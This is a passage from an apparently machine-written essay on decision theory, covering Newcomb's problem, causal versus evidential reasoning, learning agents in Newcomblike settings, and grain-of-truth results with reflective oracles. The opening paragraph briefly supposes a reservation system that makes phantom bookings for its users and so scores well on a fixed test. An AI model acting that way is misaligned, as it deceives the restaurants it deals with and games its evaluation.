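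The paper's most practical proposal is that developers test a system by letting other agents learn from its behaviour and respond, and then score the result, instead of scoring the system against fixed questions. A reservation system that makes phantom bookings to secure tables for its users might do very well in a test where restaurants never change their rules. It would do worse if the restaurants could respond by overbooking. Developers would still have to decide how quickly the simulated restaurants learn and how far ahead they plan, and the reliability of the score would depend on those choices.

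## When others predict the choice or choose alike

When Ben watches Anna's bakery through the window, her choice affects his because he sees it. Another person's choice can also be related to the agent's when neither affects the other. Someone may already have predicted what she will do, or may think so much like her that the two usually decide the same way. Her choice is then evidence of what the other person does, but does not influence it. Decision theorists disagree about whether she should use this evidence. Both sides tell her to maximise expected value, but they calculate it differently.

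### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to decision theory in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In the example, a being has often predicted other people's choices correctly and, as far as you know, has never been wrong about yours. You can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. The being has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

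| | It predicted one box | It predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, the $1 million is either already in the opaque box or not, and in both cases you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. But nearly everyone who takes only the opaque box leaves with $1 million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000.

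Nozick noted that almost everybody finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people divide about evenly over what it is. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which professional philosophers were still divided, with 39.0% saying they would take both boxes and 31.2% saying they would take one.

### Two expected values

The two sides use these formulas:

Evidential: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × v(a, s)

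Causal: U(a) = Σ P(a → s) × v(a, s)

The evidential formula, which Ruth used for the food bank, is Jeffrey's. It weights each state by its probability given that the agent does a. In the causal formula, a → s means that s would be true if the agent did a. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested this formula in a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print.

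Suppose the being is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. The evidential values are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

For the causal calculation, let p be your probability that the million is in the box. Nothing you do now can change what the being put there, so p is the same in both rows. Taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

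Lewis later proposed a version of the causal formula that averages over *dependency hypotheses*, which describe how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what she does. Tom's response plans are a simple example. The two formulas agreed for Ruth because her choice gave her no evidence about which plan Tom had. But in Newcomb's problem, your choice is strong evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true. One hypothesis is that the million is there whatever you take, and the other is that it is missing whatever you take.

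### A dilemma against a near-copy

The same disagreement arises without a predictor. Suppose Anna and her twin sister sit in separate rooms, and each has to cooperate or defect. Anna's payoff is listed first.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Anna defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each sister does better by defecting whatever the other does, but they both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Let r be the probability that Anna's twin makes the same choice as Anna, whichever choice that is. The evidential values are:

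V(cooperate) = 3r + 0 × (1 − r) = 3r

V(defect) = 1 × r + 5 × (1 − r) = 5 − 4r

Cooperating has the higher expected value when r is above 5/7, or about 0.71. If r is 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

For the causal values, Anna uses a single probability q that her twin cooperates, since her own choice can't affect it:

U(cooperate) = 3q

U(defect) = 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

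Defecting is better by 1 + q, so a causal reasoner never cooperates, even if she is certain that her twin will make the same choice.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles have the same structure. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000 or leave it, and gets $1 million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his. In Newcomb's problem, you get the million if and only if a predictor predicts that you will leave your $1,000. One way to predict your choice would be to put a replica of you in the same situation and watch what it does. Nobody has to make the prediction, as long as your million depends on what the replica does. The replica can also be a poor one, so the other prisoner, who faces the same choice, counts as a rough replica of you. A prisoner's dilemma is therefore two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner.

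The formulas can disagree even when the resemblance is weak. If k is the value of the $1,000 divided by the value of the million, Lewis shows that they disagree whenever the average reliability of the replica is above (1 + k)/2, which is 50.05% if value is proportional to money. Anna's threshold is much higher because her gain from defecting is larger relative to her gain from her twin's cooperation. If her highest payoff were 4 instead of 5, she would gain 1 by defecting and 3 from her twin's cooperation, so k would be 1/3 and the threshold 2/3.

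Lewis thought it rational to take the money however alike the two prisoners were. He accepted that there is no puzzle when they are too unlike to reach the threshold, because both formulas then recommend taking it. But he rejected the excuse that Newcomb's problem is too fanciful to matter, because prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life.

Anna's problem also depends on her being selfish. If she values her twin's payoffs as much as her own, the total is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Cooperating is then better for her whatever her twin does, so both formulas recommend it.

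### What dominance requires

The argument for taking both boxes is a dominance argument, like the businessman's argument for buying property before the election. Such an argument works only if the states are independent of the acts. Jeffrey required statistical independence, while Pearl required only causal independence, and the two requirements lead to different answers in Newcomb's problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the problem again with different states:

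| | The prediction is right | The prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act is better in both columns of the new table, so dominance doesn't apply. If we give the first column a probability of 0.99 in both rows, as in Savage's formula, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. But with the original table, the same formula makes taking both boxes better by $1,000 at any fixed probability. Savage's formula therefore gives opposite answers for two accurate descriptions of the same choice.

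Each table satisfies a different kind of independence. In the original table, your choice has no causal effect on the prediction but is evidence of it. In the second table, your choice is no evidence about whether the prediction is right, since the being is equally reliable either way. But your choice does affect whether the prediction is right, because if the being has predicted one box, taking one makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong.

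The axioms of expected utility don't specify which kind of independence the agent needs. According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Savage's theory gives the right answers if the states lie outside the causal influence of the acts. But somebody has to choose those states before applying it. In 1999, James Joyce proved a general theorem connecting preferences to expected utility. It yields causal or evidential decision theory depending on how we interpret its probabilities.

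### One box or two

The best-known argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. They point out that each of the millionaires could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes, and that a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty would have got nothing by taking only that box.

Some philosophers think this reply fails if the being is certain to be right, because the choice is then between $1 million and $1,000. Causal theorists answer that even then, someone who takes one box would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both.

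*Two-boxing is irrational* argues that if you expect to take both boxes, you don't expect to leave with $1 million, so the only aim that could justify your choice is to get more than you would if you took one box. The paper denies that this aim is enough. Lewis thinks it is enough, and takes the $1,000 because he will be $1,000 better off than if he had left it.

Medical cases are a problem for evidential theory. Suppose a gene gives people a taste for olives and also causes heart disease, but olives are harmless. Heart disease affects 20% of people who eat olives and 5% of people who don't. Ruth values eating olives at 1 and having heart disease at −100. The evidential value of eating them is 1 − 20 = −19, and the value of abstaining is −5, so according to evidential theory she should abstain. But abstaining does nothing to prevent heart disease and only avoids evidence that she has the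 gene.

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential theory by pointing out that Ruth can notice her own tastes. If she already knows that she likes olives, and 20% of people who like them have heart disease whether or not they eat them, eating is worth −19 and abstaining −20, so she should eat them. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence. In Newcomb's problem, your beliefs and desires may explain both your choice and the prediction. If you know what they are, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the box, so taking both boxes is also better according to evidential theory.

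The defence requires a lot of self-knowledge. Ruth might know what she wants but not how her desires lead to her choice. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes deliberation processes for which the defence works. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the two theories can still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than she does.

### Choices that undermine themselves

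Causal theory has trouble with a case from the philosopher Andy Egan. An assassin is deciding whether to shoot his target. He knows that shooting would be evidence that he has a brain lesion that would make him miss. Without the lesion, he would hit. Suppose 90% of people in his position who shoot have the lesion, compared with 10% of those who don't. Hitting the target is worth 10 to him, missing is worth −20 and not shooting is worth 0.

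The assassin starts out almost sure that he won't shoot, so he thinks his chance of having the lesion is about 10%. The causal value of shooting is then about 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, which is better than the 0 he gets from not shooting. But if he decides to shoot, he probably has the lesion. With a 90% chance of having it, the expected value of shooting is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17.

Jeffrey proposed testing whether an act is *ratifiable*, meaning that it would still have the highest expected value once the agent had decided on it and taken account of what she learned from deciding. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Someone who has decided on one box is almost sure the million is there, but she could still gain an extra $1,000 by taking both. Jeffrey used the test to make his theory agree with causal theory in such cases, though he later conceded that the two theories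 don't always agree.

The assassin has no ratifiable act. If he decides to shoot, holding fire looks better by 17, and if he decides not to, shooting looks better by 7. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce think that deliberation can end with him indifferent between the two. If x is the assassin's probability that he will shoot, the chance that he has the lesion is 0.1 + 0.8x, and shooting is worth 7 − 24x. He is indifferent at x = 7/24, or about 29%. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation should settle on an act. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett propose choosing the act that comes closest to being ratifiable. On their proposal the assassin should hold his fire, because holding fire falls short by 7 and shooting by 17.

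Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, concludes that neither causal nor evidential decision theory gets every case right. He thinks that Newcomb's problem supports causal theory but that some of Ahmed's examples support evidential theory. He replaces both with a rule that holds fixed the facts that the agent's decision doesn't causally affect.

### Whether an agent can predict her own choice

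The 29% in the assassin's case is a probability he assigns to his own act while he is still deciding. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think an agent shouldn't have such probabilities.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's argument. Suppose Anna thinks going to the square is $4 better than going to the station, and someone offers her a bet that she will go to the station. If the bet costs $10 and pays $15, she should accept it and go to the station, because the $5 she gains exceeds the $4 she gives up. If it costs $4 and pays $6, the odds are the same, but she should refuse because she would gain only $2. Her decision depends on the net gain rather than the odds, so no betting odds express how likely she thinks she is to go to the station.

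In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues from a bet on the option an agent already prefers. Suppose Anna plans to go to the square and is offered a bet that pays $10 if she goes. She can pay any price up to $10 without losing money, so if her betting rate is her probability, she must be certain that she will go. She must then be certain that she won't do anything else, and Levi holds that an agent who is certain she won't do something doesn't have it as an option. The only options left would be the ones she ought to choose, so rules of rational choice would never rule anything out.

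Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. A good predictor is one whose predictions usually turn out right, so the problem specifies how likely you are to take one box given that the predictor said you would. To calculate how likely that prediction is given your choice, you also need a probability for the prediction itself, and these probabilities together determine a probability for your own act. For example, if you are 90% sure that the prediction is correct given either choice, and 90% sure that you will choose as predicted given either prediction, you are committed to a 50% chance of taking one box.

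Rabinowicz answers that you can assign probabilities to the prediction given each act without assigning any others. Evidential theory requires only these conditional probabilities, although Jeffrey's original version also assigned probabilities to acts.

On Levi's view, other people can still predict the agent. Tom can be 80% sure that Ruth will help on Saturday while Ruth, who is making up her mind, has no probability for it. She can also predict her later choices. But Levi's view threatens Aumann's argument for correlated equilibrium, because a common prior gives each player a probability for her own acts. Common knowledge of rationality causes a similar problem, since it lets a player work out which of her acts she won't choose. Rabinowicz thinks many results in game theory need only the weaker assumption that everyone believes the *other* players are rational, that everyone believes this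 about everyone else, and so on.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that nobody, including an outside observer, can always predict a free agent. The claim is meant to hold even if the predictor has full information about the agent and her situation, and even if she doesn't decide at random. One obvious difficulty for a predictor is that the agent may hear the prediction and do the opposite. The being in Newcomb's problem avoids this by keeping its prediction hidden until you have chosen.

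Rabinowicz also objects to Levi's bet. A motorist stuck behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he isn't sure he will change lanes. In the same way, Anna's willingness to go to the square and bet on it doesn't show that she would accept the bet on its own. Levi replies that while she is deciding, the bet and the act form a single option, so doubt about whether she will go doesn't arise.

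Joyce's simpler answer is that a bet on your own act can change how likely you are to do it, as a thermometer can change the temperature of the liquid it measures. That makes betting a bad way to measure such probabilities, but it doesn't show that they don't exist. Aumann and Drèze found a similar fault in bets on an opponent's move, but didn't conclude that Anna has no beliefs about Ben. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) also rejects the main arguments for Levi's view and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own acts.

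Joyce and Levi's side may disagree less than they seem to. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Joyce uses "belief" for some states that Levi's side would call intentions. Joyce agrees that a deliberating agent may ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do. Ruth has stayed at home on the last ten Saturdays, but she therefore needn't treat that as settling what she will do on this one.

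### Acausal influence and policies

Some writers say that an agent has *acausal influence* over choices correlated with hers. *Embedded Agency* (2019), for example, mentions the idea that an agent should treat exact copies of herself as entirely under her "logical control".

St. Jules's original claim was that an agent should forecast how others will respond to each of her acts. Anna's twin doesn't respond to her at all, but on the acausal view Anna should still use a different forecast for each act. If r is 0.9, she should treat cooperating as raising her twin's chance of cooperating from 10% to 90%. The instruction to maximise expected value doesn't imply this, because a causal reasoner follows it too. The acausal view needs a separate premise about which differences count as results of an act. That premise also affects counterfactual impact, which depends on whether the twin's behaviour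 is taken to be the same in the two worlds being compared.

Anyone who accepts the premise still has to estimate r. Two reasonable strangers may choose alike much less than 71% of the time. Evidence that they usually agree about other things may be misleading, because they could still differ on this question.

Choosing a policy in advance removes some of the disagreement. If you can settle on a policy for Newcomb's problem before the being examines you, and it bases its prediction on that policy, then your policy causes the prediction. Both formulas then favour a policy of taking one box, with an expected $990,000 against $11,000 for taking both. A causal theorist can therefore recommend becoming the kind of person who takes one box, though many add that taking both is still the rational act once the boxes are in front of you. The toxin puzzle raises the same dispute, and a policy settles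 it only if the agent has bound herself or already accepts that she should act on her plans. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal theorists should take one box and drink the toxin, using models that include how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her acts.

With a near-copy, the causal formula's recommendation depends on when Anna adopts her policy. If someone copies her after she has adopted a policy of cooperating, her policy is a cause of what the copy does, and both formulas can recommend it. But if her twin's habits were already fixed, a policy Anna adopts today has no effect on them, and the causal formula recommends a policy of defecting. Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares's *functional decision theory* goes further than choosing a policy. Under this theory, the agent should choose as though she were deciding what her decision procedure does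 everywhere it runs, including in the predictor and in copies of her.

### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

Machines that learn by trial and error can face the same kind of problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car chose at random each morning whether to drive carefully, and other drivers didn't know which it had chosen, its records might show that careful driving worked well. But if other drivers learned that these cars always drove carefully, they might cut in front of the cars.

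Bell and colleagues studied *value-based* learners, which estimate the value of each act from experience and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable, provided that the learner's estimates become accurate and it keeps trying every act.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box is worth 5 and the hidden one is worth 10 or nothing. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the hidden box is full with probability p. Taking one box is then worth 10p on average and taking both is worth 5 + 10p. Both boxes always look better by 5, so the learner is drawn towards p = 0, where it gets 5. The value of the whole policy is

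p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

so it would get 10 if it always took one box.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in whichever city he predicts the man will choose. If escaping is worth 10 and meeting Death is worth 0, the best policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the only ratifiable policy. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value can't settle on that policy.

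A *softmax* learner does better, because it gives every act some chance of being chosen and favours those with higher estimates. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They ran at least 20,000 simulations for each rate at which the learner reduced its randomness, and the learner reliably found this policy if the reduction was slow enough. But they proved that in one problem with three acts, a softmax learner almost surely never settles on a policy. Learners that assign values to whole policies avoid this trouble in Newcomb's problem. Earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite usually found that such learners converge on the policy with the highest evidential value.

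In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that also evaluates policies. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory for agents that can't assign a probability to everything. The agent averages over the uncertainty it has probabilities for and applies maximin, the worst-case rule, to the rest.

In their Newcomb test, the visible box holds $1 and the hidden box holds $10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). On average over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent took one box when α was above 0.55 and both when it was below. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. Lewis's formula, (1 + k)/2, gives the same threshold of 0.55, since k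 is 1/10.

The researchers told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this test doesn't show that the agent can learn to take one box. The agent also faced no unknown probabilities that would call for considering the worst case, so an ordinary maximiser that compared policies using the same information would have made the same choices. The test also doesn't favour evidential theory over causal theory, because the predictor reads the policy and the policy therefore causes the prediction.

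Aryal and colleagues tested the worst-case rule separately, in problems where the rewards don't depend on the policy. In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. The first pays 1 with an unknown probability from 0.3 to 0.7, and the second pays 1 with an unknown probability from 0.4 to 0.8. These probabilities can change at every step, so past results don't help predict future ones. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. An ordinary agent that treated all the possibilities as equally likely would do the same.

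In the other problem, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The better arm is a trap in risky worlds, where it also sometimes causes a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary agent that wrongly believed that only 1% were suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. An ordinary agent that knew the true figure did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the ordinary agent with the right figure typically fell short of the best possible result by 0.4, and the infra-Bayesian agent by 39.6, because it kept avoiding the better arm.

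## When others reason about the agent in the same way

In Newcomb's problem, the being forecasts your choice, but you don't have to work out how it does so. Two people who each try to forecast the other have a harder task. Anna's forecast of Ben depends on what she thinks he expects her to do, and his expectation depends on what he thinks she expects of him. If each tried to simulate the other exactly, Anna's simulation of Ben would contain his simulation of her, which would contain her simulation of him, and so on, so neither would reach a decision.

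St. Jules's proposal needs a way out of this regress. If Anna assigns probabilities to what Ben might do, and he does the same for her, it should be possible for both sets of beliefs to be reasonable at once. Game theorists have mostly studied this in games that the same players repeat forever, because each can then learn from what the other has done.

### Beating a forecast

In a game called matching pennies, Anna and Ben each show heads or tails in every round. Anna wins $1 from Ben if the coins match, and he wins $1 from her if they don't. In the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, each shows heads with probability 1/2.

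Suppose Anna uses a computer program to calculate, from past rounds, the probability that Ben will show heads next. She shows the side with the higher probability, or heads if the two are equal. If Ben has a copy of the program, he can run it before each round to see what she will show, then show the opposite and win every time.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, uses this kind of construction to show that no forecasting rule works against every opponent. For any rule, some strategy always picks a side to which the rule gives a probability of 50% or less. Ben's strategy is hardly more complicated than Anna's program, since it is the same program with an instruction to do the opposite of what it predicts. But his strategy can't be on any list of strategies that her program could eventually learn to predict.

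Players can also fail to predict each other when neither has seen the other's program. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, describes players who are each certain that the other shows heads with a fixed probability, which they only have to learn. Suppose Anna starts as if she had seen Ben show heads 1.5 times and tails twice, while Ben starts as if he had seen Anna show heads twice and tails 1.5 times. Both add each new result to their tally and try to win the current round.

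| Round | Anna's probability that Ben shows heads | Anna shows | Ben's probability that Anna shows heads | Ben shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | tails | 57% | tails | Anna |
| 2 | 33% | tails | 44% | heads | Ben |
| 3 | 45% | tails | 36% | heads | Ben |
| 4 | 54% | heads | 31% | heads | Anna |
| 5 | 60% | heads | 40% | heads | Anna |
| 6 | 65% | heads | 47% | heads | Anna |
| 7 | 68% | heads | 53% | tails | Ben |

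The players' tallies determine their choices in each round, yet neither player ever gives the other's actual choice a probability above 65%. Each thinks the other is choosing with a fixed probability, when both are reacting to a tally. Nachbar observes that it is as if each were sure of being the more sophisticated player.

An obvious fix is to add the missing strategies to each player's list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why this process may never end. If Anna adds Ben's strategy to her list, her beliefs change, and so does her best reply, which may not be on his list. If he adds it, his best reply changes too, and so on. The players need a list that already contains the best replies to beliefs about everything on it. Finding a large list of this kind is called the *grain of truth problem*.

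### Learning with a grain of truth

The name comes from a condition in a theorem from Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). The theorem is about players who repeat a game forever and see everything the others do. Each knows her own payoffs, maximises her expected total payoff (with later rounds counting for less), and updates her beliefs about the others' strategies by Bayes' rule. Her beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give a positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are using. If everyone's beliefs meet this condition, the players eventually predict one another's play accurately, and their play gets arbitrarily close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

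Even a small grain of truth is enough for good forecasts. Suppose Ben's strategy is deterministic and Anna initially gives it a probability of 1/1,000. However long they play, the probability she gave to his whole sequence of choices can't fall below 1/1,000, because his strategy alone contributes that much. Each round in which she gives his actual choice a probability of 50% or less cuts that probability by at least half. Ten such rounds would bring it to 1/1,024 or lower, so there can be at most nine.

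Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each round has the payoffs that Anna and her twin faced: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Each player is certain that the other is using one of these strategies. The first is never to be the first to defect. The others are to cooperate until a particular round and defect from then on, with one strategy for each possible round. Under all of them, a player whose opponent defects will defect forever afterwards.

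Suppose a payoff is worth 10% less for each round that Anna has to wait for it. If she is sure that Ben will never defect first, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to her. Defecting now is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, because after this round she would get 1 per round. Now suppose she is sure he will cooperate in this round, but thinks there is a probability x that he will defect in the next one, and that otherwise he will never defect first. Cooperating until he defects is then worth

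3 + 0.9 × (9x + 30(1 − x)) = 30 − 18.9x,

so she should defect now if x is above about 85%.

Whichever she does, her strategy is on the list. Once either player defects, both expect defection forever, and their best reply is to defect too. The list therefore contains the best replies to the strategies on it, whatever probabilities the players start with.

But the starting probabilities affect which equilibrium they reach. If both think the other will probably never defect first, they can cooperate forever, but if one expects an early defection, they may soon be earning only 1 per round. The theorem also guarantees accurate forecasts only of what actually happens. If both always cooperate, Anna never finds out what Ben would have done if she had defected, so she may stay wrong about that.

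### Why larger lists fail

The list in the prisoner's dilemma is short and rather artificial. Nachbar (1997), the published version of the paper, shows that many lists that are more natural don't work. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain wouldn't be used.

His *Beliefs in Repeated Games* sets out the problem as a conflict between three conditions:

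- *Learnability*: if both players use strategies on the lists, each learns to predict the other.
- *Consistency*: each player has a best reply to her own beliefs that is on the other player's list of what she might do.
- *Diversity*: roughly, the lists treat the two players alike, include simple variants of each strategy (such as one with heads and tails swapped), and contain a deterministic counterpart for every strategy that randomises.

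Matching pennies shows why the conditions conflict. For any deterministic strategy that Ben thinks Anna might use, diversity means that Anna's list for Ben includes the strategy that beats it in every round, which Nachbar calls its *evil twin*. If Ben used the evil twin, Anna would learn to predict it and see that her own strategy would keep losing, when she could win half the time by tossing a coin. A strategy that keeps losing anyway can't be a best reply to beliefs that allow for the evil twin. Randomising doesn't help, because a randomised strategy is a best reply only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are best replies too, and at least one of those is a strategy Ben thinks Anna might use.

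The 1997 theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, provided the players are impatient enough. In matching pennies and some other games, it holds no matter how patient they are. The later paper extends the result to players who randomise and are slightly less than rational, in that they are content with nearly the best payoff.

Limiting how complicated the strategies can be doesn't help either. Suppose Anna assumes that Ben's choices depend only on the last ten rounds. To exploit everything she can learn about such an opponent, she needs a strategy that uses more than the last ten rounds, so Ben is wrong if he makes the same assumption about her.

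Nachbar claims only that we can't count on learning to succeed, not that it must fail. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies on a list, not all of them. He shows that this weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games, in which the players want their choices to fit together.

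Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, assume that neither player knows exactly how much the other values winning, but make no assumptions about the players' beliefs or how they learn. In their version of matching pennies, the prize depends on how a player wins. For example, one player gets an ice cream if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails, and only she knows how much she likes each.

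Suppose Anna wins if her coin matches Ben's, and Ben wins if it doesn't. If Anna forecasts that Ben will probably show heads, she shows heads for certain. If Ben also forecasts well, he expects this and shows tails, so her forecast is wrong. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them randomises. But someone who maximises expected value has a reason to randomise only if both sides are worth exactly the same to them. If Ben values winning with tails at 1.02, winning with heads at 0.97 and losing at 0, he is indifferent only if he thinks Anna will show heads with a probability of exactly 97/199, or about 48.7%.

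After ten rounds there are just over a million possible records of play, so Ben's forecast can take at most that many values. But his tastes could be any numbers within a range, so the probability that they make him exactly indifferent at one of those forecasts is zero.

This argument applies to players who care only about the current round, but Foster and Young prove the result for players who look ahead as well. They start with a two-person zero-sum game in which, at every equilibrium, both players choose every option with some probability above zero. They then alter each payoff once by a small random amount. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and the players don't come close to playing a Nash equilibrium.

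An outside observer might still see a regular pattern. If Anna and Ben keep tallies, as in the table, the overall share of heads approaches the equilibrium share, but knowing this share doesn't tell Anna what Ben will do next.

### Questions about programs that ask questions

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues construct a very large list that does contain its own best replies. They use a *reflective oracle*, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult and that may answer questions no ordinary program could.

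A reflective oracle answers questions of this form: "Given this record of play, is the probability that program T shows heads greater than p?" T may toss coins, and it may also put questions to the same oracle. The oracle has to follow three rules:

1. If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
2. If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
3. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

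The third rule prevents a contradiction. Imagine a program that queries an oracle about whether its own probability of showing heads is greater than 1/2, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would always show tails, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always show heads. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program shows heads with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may answer randomly. If the threshold were 0.3 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time.

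Some programs can run forever without outputting heads or tails. Suppose one outputs heads with probability 0.4, tails with probability 0.3, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle assigns the remaining 0.3 to heads, tails or both, so it may treat the probability of heads as anything from 0.4 to 0.7.

With such an oracle, a program can forecast another without simulating it, which avoids the regress. It queries the oracle on whether the probability of heads is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to a range about 0.001 wide.

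Suppose Anna and Ben each leave their choice in matching pennies to a program, and each program can query an oracle about whether the other is more likely to show heads or tails. Anna's program shows whichever side Ben's is more likely to show, and Ben's shows the opposite of whichever side Anna's is more likely to show. If Ben's probability of heads were above 1/2, Anna's program would always show heads, so his would always show tails, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so it must be exactly 1/2, and the same argument applies to Anna's program. The oracle therefore answers both programs at random, and each shows heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

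The oracle's answers determine what the programs do, which in turn determines which answers are correct. A set of answers that is correct about the behaviour it produces is a *fixed point*. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a fixed point exists for all programs at once. Wyeth and colleagues used this result to show that any game a program can describe has strategies that are best replies to one another and that programs with the oracle can carry out.

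### Learning about strangers

In that example, Anna and Ben knew which program the other was using. Wyeth and colleagues also consider players who don't know this. Each player's list contains every strategy a program with access to the oracle can carry out. The list therefore includes every strategy an ordinary program could carry out, because a program doesn't have to use the oracle.

The list of possible programs also contains the best replies to beliefs about which of them an opponent is running. A program can calculate the expected value of each act to any desired precision by querying the oracle. Since no approximation can show that two acts are exactly equal in value, the program makes one more query to choose between them, and the oracle may answer at random if they tie. The possible programs can be numbered, so a player can give each one a positive probability. A program with the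 oracle can also compute the resulting forecast of an unknown opponent.

If the players know the game and repeat it forever, their beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a best reply that doesn't randomise.

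The construction avoids Nachbar's theorem because some randomised strategies on the list have no deterministic counterpart. One such strategy asks the oracle in round t about program t, and does the opposite of what the oracle predicts that program will do. Every deterministic program therefore makes at least one choice that this strategy would never make.

Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because Wyeth and colleagues don't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real amounts. The oracle can also make two acts exactly equal in value, because it assigns the missing probability of programs that never finish. This is compatible with Foster and Young's result that such a tie has no chance of arising by accident, but players without an oracle have no obvious way to produce one.

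*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), an earlier version of this work, showed that Bayesian maximisers may never learn to play well if the players don't know the game. Suppose Anna wrongly thinks that applying for a pitch at a new market would probably get her banned from every market. She never applies, so she never finds out that she is wrong.

The solution in both papers is *Thompson sampling*. The player picks a hypothesis about the world at random, choosing each with its current probability, and does what would be best if it were true. After a while she picks again. If Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that the new market is friendly, she will sometimes act as though it is. Wyeth and colleagues prove that when all players do this, the probability that each is playing almost a best reply approaches 1. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist.

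This second result supports St. Jules less than the first, because someone who uses Thompson sampling doesn't always take the act with the highest expected value. If Anna is right to fear being banned, she could lose a lot by applying.

### What the oracle costs

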